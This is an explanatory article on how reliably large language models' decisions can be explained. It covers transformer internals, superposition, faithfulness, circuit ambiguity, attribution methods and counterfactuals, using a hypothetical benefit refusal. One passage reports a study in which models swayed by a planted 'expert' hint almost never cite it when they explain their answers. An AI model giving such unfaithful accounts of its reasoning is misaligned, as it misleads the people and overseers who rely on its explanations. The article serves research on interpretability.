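# How reliable are explanations of large AI models' decisions, and can they justify public decisions?

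## What happens inside a large language model, and what there is to explain

To explain an AI model's output is to tell a person why the model produced it. People most need explanations when an output affects someone's rights or income, and public bodies now use AI in such work. PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026) covers US states that use AI to handle unemployment claims, court cases and permits. Robles (2026), in *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*, reported on similar technology at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. According to Representative Nikki Budzinski, some of the department's employees say it produces incorrect information.

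Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, are hard to explain because nobody wrote down the rules they follow. A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters little by little until the network predicts text well. Anthropic, which makes Claude, writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the strategies a model learns during training arrive "inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

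### From text to a probability

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Developers build the list before training, usually with a program that starts from single characters and keeps merging the pair that most often occurs together. The company Arcee built a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens for its model Trinity Large from a sample of about 48 gigabytes of text, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026).

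The network then replaces each token with a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which changes them. The list at one layer, for one position in the text, is called an activation. Kimi K3, a model whose parameters the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 93 layers and 7,168 numbers in each activation, according to its model card.

Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions in the text. At every position, the network uses the activations to compute three short lists of numbers, called a "query", a "key" and a "value". It compares each position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and sums the corresponding values in proportion to their weights. In the phrase "no income record for March", attention can carry information from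 "no" to the position of "March", making the activation there different from the one in "an income record for March".

The second part, the feed-forward block, processes each position separately. It multiplies the activation by a table of parameters to get a longer list, whose entries are the block's neurons. It then applies a simple function to every entry (one common choice turns negative numbers into zero) and uses another multiplication to return the list to its original length. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes a rough division in which attention routes and combines information across positions, and feed-forward blocks transform it and often retrieve facts.

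Neither part overwrites the activation. Both add to it, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out in a short formula, here in simpler notation:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the activation that enters layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ is what attention adds, and $m_\ell$ is what the feed-forward block adds. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, a view that goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). The last activation equals the first one plus everything the blocks added, so an analyst who wants to explain the result can split it into contributions. These contributions are not independent, because what a block in layer 50 adds depends on everything already in the total at that point.

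After the last layer the network computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the vocabulary had only three tokens, "refuse", "pay" and "ask", with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67, 24 and 9 percent. The program around the network either picks the most likely token or draws one at random according to these probabilities. *Failure by Interference* (2025) describes both methods as typical. The program adds the chosen token to the text and runs the network again, so a two-hundred-word letter takes at least two hundred runs. If the program draws at random, the same file can lead to "refuse" on one run and "pay" on the next, so the random draw is part of the reason for a refusal.

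Some of the newest models depart from this standard design. Most layers in Kimi K3 use a form of attention that keeps a summary of fixed size instead of comparing every pair of positions, which takes less computation (*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, 2026). Kimi K3 also replaces the plain running total. According to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), the network groups its layers into eight blocks and at each step forms a weighted mixture of at most nine stored lists. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 has a different change, a wider residual path, as Raschka notes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. An analyst can still write Kimi K3's activations as sums, but the weights in those sums change with the text, which makes it harder to work out what each part contributes.

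### Why access to every number falls short of understanding

Anyone with enough hardware can run Kimi K3 and record every number it computes. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them to process each token. A file of 5,000 tokens produces about 3.3 billion unlabelled numbers, even counting only one vector of 7,168 numbers per token at each of the model's 93 layers.

Size is only part of the difficulty. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that in some parts of a network, including the residual stream, the individual numbers have no special significance. An engineer could transform each list of numbers with a reversible operation, build the reverse operation into the parameters that read the list, and get a model that behaves identically with different numbers inside. Asking what the 4,012th number in an activation means is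 therefore a little like asking what a town's east–west coordinate means before anyone has fixed which way is east.

Neurons look more promising, because the feed-forward block singles them out by applying its function to each one separately. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things with no evident connection. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a very small language model with one layer and 512 neurons, and found a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. An analyst who sees such a neuron respond strongly to a benefit claim learns very little.

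The leading explanation for this is the superposition hypothesis, which is that networks store more concepts than their activations have dimensions (numbers in the list). It is based on the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction, called a feature, in the space of possible activations. In a well-known example, older language programs assigned each word a list of numbers, and "king" minus "man" plus "woman" came out close to "queen", as if one direction stood for gender and another for royalty.

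Elhage and colleagues showed in very small networks how the packing can work. They trained a network to squeeze five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles to each other, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent in 80 percent of the examples, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it kept all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

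In the pentagon arrangement, features interfere with one another. Neighbouring directions lie 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is present at strength 1, a reading along either neighbour gives cos 72°, about 0.31, even though that neighbouring feature is absent. Readings along the two remaining directions give about −0.81. The network can discard negative readings and cut off small positive ones, which works as long as few features are present together. When several are, their false readings add up and the network can no longer separate the present features from the absent ones. Large networks have far more room. A space of $n$ dimensions holds only $n$ directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with $n$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) infers that rare concepts are the natural candidates for shared space, while frequent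 ones may need cleaner directions of their own.

It is unsettled how far this carries over to large language models. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and four years later Barez and colleagues still classed superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for it, because they can arise in another way. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common situations, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the network predicts that token correctly and guesses among three tokens in the other situations, for an average error of about 0.8 on the measure used in training. If it fires in two of the four, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the error falls to about 0.7. Training favours the lower error,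 and therefore the neuron with two meanings, even without superposition. Under either explanation, reading the network neuron by neuron does not recover the concepts it uses.

### One refused claim and three questions

Suppose a benefits office gives a claimant's file to a language model. The office asks for proof of income for three months, but the record for March is missing. The file also contains the claimant's address, which has no bearing on entitlement. The model recommends refusal, and a caseworker accepts the recommendation. The office has to explain the decision in a letter, and writes that it refused the claim because the income record for March is missing.

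Someone who asks the office to explain itself might be asking how the model works in general, why it recommended refusal for this file, or whether refusal was right. People easily confuse these questions. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes local explanations, which account for a single output, from global or mechanistic explanations, which describe how the model works as a whole. Someone could understand attention and feed-forward blocks perfectly and still not know what in this claimant's file led the model to recommend refusal.

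Whether an output is correct is a separate question from how the model produced it. Anthropic researchers studied a version of Claude as it added 36 and 59, and found two computations running in parallel, one estimating the rough size of the answer and the other working out the last digit. Anyone can check on paper that 95 is correct without knowing how the model got it.

The model could have recommended refusing the claim for at least two reasons. One is the missing income record for March. If that was the reason, the model would have recommended payment had the claimant sent the record, and a different address would have made no difference. Another is the claimant's address, if the model learned during training to associate that part of town with refused claims. In that case, the March record would have changed nothing, but an address across the river would have led to payment. The office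 could send the same letter in either case, because the March record really is missing and a caseworker or model can cite it as a presentable ground for refusal.

Neither the letter nor the recommendation shows which of the two happened. Barez and colleagues point out that two models can behave identically but compute their outputs in radically different ways, one relying on sound features of the input and the other on a brittle shortcut. The office could change the file and run the model again, which would identify the cause if only one of the two was at work. But both may have been present, each enough on its own to produce the refusal. In that case, the model would still refuse if the office only supplied the March record or only changed the address, and a tester who made one change at a time could wrongly conclude that neither was a cause.

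What caused the model's recommendation is a separate question from whether the office should have refused. If the office's rules require refusal whenever a record is missing, the outcome is correct even if the address produced it. Refusal is wrong if the rules require the office to ask for the missing record first, even if the model responded only to that missing record. The claimant may care about both questions, but the letter is faithful only if the missing record actually produced the recommendation.

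Researchers use four kinds of methods to try to explain why a model gave a particular output. Attribution methods score how much each part of the input contributed, such as the gap in the income records or the address. A second kind searches the activations for features and traces the circuits, the parts of the computation through which those features lead to the output. A third translates activations into ordinary sentences, usually with the help of a language model. The fourth is self-explanation, in which someone asks the model to write out its reasons.

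Some of these methods require much more of the office than others. Searching for features or translating activations requires access to the inside of the model, which users often lack, as Barez and colleagues note. An office that rents a model over the internet can usually vary the file and compare the outputs, which is enough for some attribution methods. To get a self-explanation, the office only has to ask the model one more question.

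## What makes an explanation reliable

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation of a model's output is faithful if it correctly describes how the model produced that output, and plausible if people find it convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) warns against treating the two as the same, because a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences.

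An explanation of a model's answer is unfaithful if it omits the main cause of that answer, however sensible it sounds. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, tested for such omissions with 2,116 multiple-choice questions from a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Each question followed a sentence stating that an expert had concluded that the answer was a particular option, which was always wrong. This sentence made three language models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked to explain their choices, the models almost never mentioned the expert. In three of the four models tested, at most 1.8 percent of the explanations attributed the answer to the sentence, and in the fourth 6.4 percent did.

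An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. Suppose the benefit claimant's address led the model to recommend refusal. A letter that gave the address as the reason would be faithful, but hardly anyone would accept it as a reason for refusing a benefit. The letter would be valuable because it would reveal that the model was doing something wrong.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues that training models to give plausible explanations, ones that people find convincing, creates a conflict of incentives between the system and its reader. It treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue. According to *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), the way developers train language models already favours plausibility. The paper gives the example of a doctor who accepts an unfaithful explanation from a decision-support system without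 checking it and chooses the wrong treatment.

Plausibility is also much easier to check than faithfulness. Anyone can judge whether an explanation is convincing by reading it, but researchers have to test faithfulness indirectly, because it cannot be judged from the text and the activations inside the model are not labelled as reasons. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these tests rest on different assumptions, so their results can vary across tasks and models.

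### Five dimensions of reliability

In a November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues complain that researchers judge each kind of method by a different standard and often report only selected examples. They propose evaluating every method that looks inside a model on five dimensions: attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and usefulness to people, which they call human interpretability.

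Several of these depend on interventions, in which an analyst changes something inside the model and measures how the output changes. Let $S$ be any part of the model, from a single neuron to a whole circuit, and let $M$ be a number that measures the behaviour of interest, such as a refusal score. The analyst replaces the activations of $S$ with reference values, for example zeros, and records how far the score falls on input $x$:

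$$s(S,x) = M(x) - M(x \text{ with } S \text{ replaced})$$

Attribution faithfulness is the agreement between the importance a method assigns to a component and the measured effect of intervening on that component. This agreement can be measured in more than one way. Suppose a method gives a component scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on three files, while the measured effects are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The scores correlate perfectly with the effects, so the method correctly identifies the file in which the component matters most. But every score is 0.3 too low, so an analyst who took the scores literally would underestimate the component's effect on all three files.

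Completeness is how much of the behaviour the explanation covers. If replacing a component noticeably changes the score in 150 of 200 refused claims, the explanation's coverage is 0.75, and the other 50 refusals need another explanation. Evaluators have to decide what counts as a noticeable change, and Barez and colleagues concede that such thresholds may have no theoretical basis.

An explanation is stable if it survives changes that should make no difference, such as a new random starting point for the method or a different wording of the same file. For rewordings, the survey suggests a score that compares the variance of the effect with its average square:

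$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(s)}{\operatorname{mean}(s^2)}$$

If a component has an effect of 0.6 on one wording and 0.2 on another, the variance is 0.04 and the average squared effect is 0.2, so consistency is 0.8. A single summary number can be misleading, because 0.8 sounds high for an effect three times as large on one wording as on the other.

Causal validity is about whether the component is responsible for the behaviour. The two main measures, averaged over many inputs, are

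$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M_{\text{without } S}}{M_{\text{full}}}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M_{S \text{ alone}}}{M_{\text{full}}}$$

Suppose the full model gives a refusal score of 0.9. If removing a component lowers the score to 0.3, the component's necessity is 1 − 0.3/0.9, or about 0.67. If keeping that component and replacing everything else gives a score of 0.45, the component's sufficiency is 0.45/0.9 = 0.5.

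A component's sufficiency and necessity do not have to add up to one. When either of two components can produce a refusal alone, each has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0, because the other still produces the refusal if one is removed. When a refusal requires both, each has a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of 0. An analyst who runs only one of the two tests can therefore dismiss a component that matters. According to Barez and colleagues, circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically account for 60 to 80 percent of the variance in a behaviour.

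The results also depend on what the analyst puts in place of the removed activations. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave a small model questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers, and selected 12 neurons with a strong influence on the result. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 percent, while doing the same to 12 random neurons changed almost nothing. But replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other capital questions barely changed the preference, because the values were nearly the same on every question. The model relied on this constant signal, but there was no evidence that the signal carried information about any city, as the zeroing test alone had seemed to show.

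A model cannot refuse a request without the components it needs to write any coherent text, but those components explain nothing about refusals in particular. Barez and colleagues therefore add a measure of specificity, which divides a component's effect on the target behaviour by the sum of its effects on that behaviour and several others. Specificity can conflict with stability. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examined five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and found that circuits made of large components, such as whole feed-forward blocks, stayed much the same from one example to the next but overlapped heavily between unrelated tasks. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to particular tasks but changed from example to example.

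The last dimension is usefulness to people. One measure is how much better people predict the model's behaviour on new inputs after seeing the explanation. If caseworkers predict 60 percent of the model's recommendations correctly without the explanation and 75 percent with it, the explanation's utility is 0.15. This test is harder to pass than plausibility, because a convincing but false explanation would not improve their predictions and could make them worse. It also requires studies with human readers, which are slow and expensive.

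### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested a great many places and did not correct for those that would pass by chance.

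*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on explaining AI has the same problem. A network with random parameters has learned nothing, so it contains no mechanism for detecting emotions, facts or anything else. Yet attribution methods, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches have all produced reasonable-looking explanations of random networks.

This can happen with probing, in which researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read some property of a text from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, they may conclude that the network represents the property. But random layers jumble the information in a text without erasing all of it, and a probe can learn to pick out what is left. In the paper's example, a probe on the activations of a randomised copy of BERT, an older language model, could tell positive from negative film reviews better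 than chance.

The simplest remedy is to run the same method on many randomised copies of the network and compare. If $k$ out of $B$ copies score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value, which measures how easily a network without the mechanism could produce such a result, is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

If none of 20 randomised copies matches the trained network, $p$ is 1/21, or just under 0.05. In the film-review experiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but no layer passed the test against 100 randomised copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. A third experiment probed the model Pythia-160m for the geographical coordinates of place names. Before the text had passed through any layer, the token activations already accounted for about 45 percent of the variation in the coordinates. By the final layers, however, the trained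 network passed the test, scoring well above its randomised copies, which suggests that it learned more about location during training.

Beating a random network is still a weak test, as the paper acknowledges, and other comparisons can be more demanding. In one of the models in the expert experiment, Eftekharizadeh found a direction in activation space that tracked which option the expert had named, with an $R^2$ of 0.95 (1 would be perfect). Changing the activations along this direction shifted the model's next-word probabilities more than changing them along a comparable random direction, as one would expect if the model were using the information. But when Eftekharizadeh scrambled the labels and repeated the procedure, the resulting direction produced 61 to 76 percent of the same effect. Most of the effect therefore did not depend on the expert's choice, which a comparison with random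 directions alone would not have revealed.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* goes further and proposes to treat every explanation as a statistical estimate. In this view an explanation is a simplified stand-in for the model, and its job is to give correct answers to a chosen set of questions about what the model would do. Researchers have to state which questions they chose, which explanations they allowed and how they measured error. The best explanation $e$ is the one with the lowest average error over the questions $q$:

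$$L(e) = \operatorname{mean}_q \, D(\text{model's answer to } q, \; \text{answer predicted from } e)$$

An explanation's measured error depends on which cases the office tests. In the earlier benefit claim, the missing March record and the address were each enough for a refusal. The office could test four files: the original, one with the record added, one with a new address and one with both changes. Only the last leads to payment. Someone who believes the record was the only cause will wrongly expect payment when the office adds only the record, which is one mistake in four, or an error of 0.25. Someone who blames only the address also makes one mistake. The explanation that either was enough predicts all four results correctly. But if the office tests only the original file, all three explanations have an error of zero.

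An explanation is identifiable when it is the only one that passes the tests in use. Here, that happens only when the office tests changed files. Preferring the simplest explanation would not help, because "the record" and "the address" are equally simple and both wrong. The paper proves the same point for a minimal network with two interchangeable pathways. It also shows that if some explanation answers every question correctly, adding questions can reduce the number of perfect explanations but never increase it.

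### A tiny network with 45,702 explanations

Nobody can list all the possible explanations of a large model to see how many would pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a network small enough to make this possible in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Its only task was to compute XOR, which takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise.

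Engineers can build XOR from simpler logical operations in several ways. For example, they can check that at least one input is 1 but not both, or they can rule out the two cases in which the inputs are equal. A full explanation of the network has to state which operations it uses and which neurons carry them out. The researchers tried the two strategies that people use to explain larger networks.

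The researchers' "where-then-what" strategy starts by locating the computation. They listed every possible circuit in the network and tested each one by deleting everything outside it and checking whether what remained still computed XOR. In 85 circuits, it did so without error. For each of these, they looked for logical operations that fitted the activations of its neurons. They found an average of 535.8 complete interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

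The other strategy, "what-then-where", starts with a candidate algorithm and searches for neurons that hold its intermediate results. To test a match, the researchers ran the network on one input, copied the activations of the chosen neurons into a run on another input, and checked whether the output changed exactly as the algorithm required. They tried two algorithms by hand and accepted only perfect scores. Both algorithms passed, with a total of 159 different ways of assigning their intermediate results to neurons.

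Together the two strategies produced 45,702 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another. Some of the ambiguity comes from choosing the activation above which a neuron counts as "on", as the researchers had to do for a circuit in a second network of the same size. With a threshold of −0.003, the neuron was off only when both inputs were 1, but with a threshold of 0.321, it was on only when both inputs were 0. These are different logical operations, and either could form part of a consistent account of the whole circuit. The second network had 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 interpretations, and four of the 56 algorithms that the researchers listed matched it perfectly.

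Larger networks had even more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the researchers left out the largest circuits to keep the count manageable. None of the networks had only one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four operations. This gives some reason to hope that language models, which use the same parameters for a great many tasks, also have fewer explanations, but XOR networks are too different from language models for the study to show whether they do.

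### Whether large language models have the same problem

Several studies from 2026 have looked for competing explanations in real language models. They cannot list every possible explanation, but they can show that more than one exists.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied GPT-2, an early language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They searched for a small set of connections that could do the task with all others switched off, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. The two sets contained 1,158 and 1,289 connections and both got every sentence right, although they shared only 96. On eight other tasks the overlap was also low, between about 5 and 11 percent. Only 11 connections appeared in all 20 searches on the original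 task.

The sets are less independent than these figures make them look. When Chen and colleagues kept only the connections that the sets had in common, the remaining 11 still completed more than 90 percent of the sentences correctly. Three connections alone completed 86.7 percent correctly. Removing any one of those three from the full model made almost no difference, but removing any two reduced accuracy to about 31 percent. The sets therefore differed in most of their connections but shared a few that accounted for much of their accuracy. Even those few were not indispensable, because when the researchers split the sentences into two groups by the order of the names, they found working sets for each group without them.

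Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, also suspect that circuits that look different can implement the same mechanism. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a task that involved copying a sequence the model had already seen. Circuits found on sequences of common tokens had different connections from those found on rare tokens, but each kind also worked on the other kind of sequence. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small networks to use two separate rules, and the tests distinguished the two rules.

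The same study found a serious weakness in a common test of sufficiency. Many researchers keep every outgoing connection of the parts they select, including connections outside the circuit. In the copying task, this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

Circuits can also differ because the method is unstable. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that small changes to the data or the settings led to very different circuits. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) suggests that a model may also really process different examples of one task in different ways. In that study, circuits from one version of a task sometimes worked poorly on another. Bayat Makou and colleagues found the opposite on copying and grammatical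 agreement, so the result may depend on the task.

Yavuz came closest to the exhaustive method of the XOR study. Three models with one to two billion parameters answered questions that require two steps, for example from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and gave them the activations they had when the model answered only the first step. In 28 of 32 cases, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", over the correct one. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of neurons. Often a few neurons were enough to cause the change, and in 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each cause it.

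Separate subsets worked much more often when the model was unsure of its answer. They worked in 13 of the 15 cases where it only modestly preferred the correct answer, but in just 4 of the 13 where its preference was strong. Yavuz calls the pattern exploratory because the cutoff between the two groups was chosen after some of the results had been seen. If the pattern holds more widely, borderline benefit claims would have the most competing explanations.

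Even after a successful intervention, a causal claim still depends on assumptions, and *Position* (2026) argues that researchers should state them. For example, someone who copies activations from one run into another usually assumes that the selected components account for every causal pathway and that the copying does not switch on a dormant one. Both assumptions can be false in a model with redundant parts.

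### When several explanations are good enough

Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that an explanation does not have to be unique, and is good enough if it lets people predict and control what a model does. They mention a precedent from physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient.

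The response works fairly well for debugging. An engineer who wants the benefits model to ignore addresses can use any explanation that leads to a successful repair. If two circuits both correctly predict what a change to the model will do, the engineer has no practical need to know which is real. But the repair has to work on files that nobody has tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that explanations that fit existing data equally well can make different predictions about new data. If the address affects the recommendation through two pathways and the engineer disables only one, the model may keep refusing the same people.

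It is less convincing when the claimant asks the office for the reason. How much it matters to the claimant that several explanations fit depends on where they disagree. If thousands of circuits fit the refusal but all of them trace it to the missing March record, the office can give the record as the cause, and the claimant does not need to know which neurons were involved. If half of the circuits trace the refusal to the address instead, the office cannot pick the record just because it makes for a better letter. It would have to test more changes to the file, or admit that it does not know which of the two caused the refusal. If the tests show that each was enough on its own, a letter that mentions only the missing record gives a real cause but leaves out another.

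## Scoring the parts of the input

In the benefit claim, an attribution method could score single words, sentences or whole items such as the address. The model's output must also be a number, so researchers usually use the probability of one token, here "refuse".

### Removing words

The simplest method is occlusion, which *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes as masking or replacing one part at a time and measuring the change. If the probability of "refuse" is 0.9 for the full file and 0.3 without the sentence about March, that sentence scores 0.6. Occlusion is one of the methods an office can use if it rents its model.

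It is hard to decide what a file without the sentence should look like. Deleting words can leave text unlike anything in the model's training data, and the probability may fall for that reason alone. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), removal is a valid test only if developers trained the model on texts with parts missing. In tests on short biographies, *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) also found that removing the relevant sentences had a limited effect, because models can fill the gap with plausible text from memory.

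### Gradients and integrated gradients

Someone who has the model's parameters can use gradients instead. A gradient measures how fast the output would change if one number in the input changed slightly. A single calculation gives the gradients for the whole input. For text, the input numbers are the ones in the list that represents each token.

A gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is the only reason the output is not 0. Their solution, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of information. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the real input $x$, and multiplies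 the average by the distance travelled:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by 2 gives a score of 1, the full change in the output. In general, the scores of all the parts add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a baseline in which every token's list is all zeros.

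They also argued that only their method satisfies certain reasonable requirements, or axioms. Others later found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of axioms, each of which only this method satisfies within a class of methods.

### LIME and Shapley values

LIME, another widely used method, imitates the model near one input with a much simpler formula. The analyst makes many copies of the text with different words missing, runs the model on each copy, and looks for the weights $\phi_i$ that best reproduce the results:

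$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if word $i$ is present in the copy and 0 if it is missing. Copies close to the original count for more. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, describe a study that applied LIME to a version of BERT trained to detect fake news, and highlighted the words that made the verdict "fake" more likely. The analyst chooses how quickly a copy's influence falls with its distance from the original. The usual choices are rules of thumb, and with them the weights may not add up to the model's actual output.

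Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint project among its participants. To apply them to a text, imagine starting from an empty file and adding the parts one by one. Each part gets credit for the change in the output when it arrives. Because that change can depend on what is already there, the method averages the credit over every possible order. If $v(S)$ is the output when only the parts in the set $S$ are present, and there are $n$ parts in the full set $N$, then part $i$ gets

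$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in $S$ come before $i$.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) turned this idea into SHAP, a popular family of methods. They proved that among formulas of LIME's additive form, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the scores add up to the output, missing parts score zero, and if the model changes so that a part contributes at least as much in every combination, that part's score doesn't fall. They also worked out how to weight LIME's copies so that LIME produces Shapley values.

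Exact calculation requires a value for every subset of the parts, or more than a million runs for 20 parts, so SHAP programs estimate the scores from samples. The analyst also has to define $v(S)$, because a language model cannot process half an address as "absent". The analyst can replace the missing parts with reference values or average over what usually accompanies the remaining parts. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that these two options agree only when the parts are statistically independent, which words in a text rarely are.

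### Two rules with the same scores

Suppose item A in the claimant's file is the missing March record, and item B is an address in a particular district. In the baseline file, the record is complete and the address is in another district. One model follows Rule 1 and refuses the claim if A and B are both present. Another follows Rule 2 and refuses the claim if either is present. A refusal is scored as 1 and a payment as 0.

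The claimant's file contains both items, so both rules refuse it. With two items there are only two orders to average over:

| Order in which the items are added | Credit under rule 1 | Credit under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | A: 0, B: 1 | A: 1, B: 0 |
| B, then A | A: 1, B: 0 | A: 0, B: 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | A: ½, B: ½ | A: ½, B: ½ |

The second item alone causes the refusal under rule 1, and the first alone causes it under rule 2. The averages are the same under both rules, but if the claimant sends the March record, the office pays under rule 1 and still refuses under rule 2. She cannot tell from the scores whether sending the record would be enough, or whether she also has to contest the use of her address.

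These values are exact, so more computing power would not help distinguish the two rules. Any other method whose scores must add up to the total change, which is 1, and must be equal for interchangeable items would also give each item one half under either rule. Occlusion does distinguish the rules. It removes one item at a time from the full file, and gives both items a score of 1 under rule 1 and 0 under rule 2. But the zeros wrongly imply that neither item mattered, a problem with any test that makes one change at a time when either cause is enough on its own.

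A score for the pair would distinguish the two rules. The quantity $v(AB) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\emptyset)$ is 1 under rule 1, where both items are required, and −1 under rule 2, where either is enough. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* instead uses attention links to score pairs of words and of longer passages. But a 500-word file has 124,750 pairs of words, and a rule can involve three or more items.

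*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that for some functions, a feature that is irrelevant to the prediction has a higher exact Shapley value than a relevant one, and a relevant feature can have a value of zero.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, for example "had your monthly income been €100 lower, the office would have paid". The scores lack this information. Under rule 1, the office can truthfully write that it would have paid if the claimant had sent the March record. Under rule 2, that sentence is false, because the smallest change that leads to payment involves both the record and the address. The EU's highest court has also pointed to varying a person's data as a way to explain an automated result.

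To find such a change, the office looks for the nearest input with a different outcome. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) notes that "nearest" depends on a cost function that the user supplies. Somebody has to decide whether €100 less income is a bigger change than one more dependent child.

A decision usually has many counterfactuals, and each can be true while leaving out something important. Under rule 1, a different address would also have led to payment, so an office that mentions only the March record gives the claimant useful advice but hides that her address counted against her. Some counterfactuals describe changes that nobody can make, such as being ten years older or having lived elsewhere last year. These are useless as advice but can still provide grounds for a complaint. A claimant who learns that an address across the river would have led to payment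 can contest the use of her address.

A counterfactual can also include changes that do nothing. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) discusses one with five changed features. Undoing the first change alone brings back the original result, the next three matter only in combination, and the fifth has no effect. Someone who sees only the list cannot tell how much each change matters, but computing Shapley values on the changes can help. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) similarly uses inputs with a different outcome as the baseline, and adds the direction each feature would have to move.

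### What scores cannot guarantee

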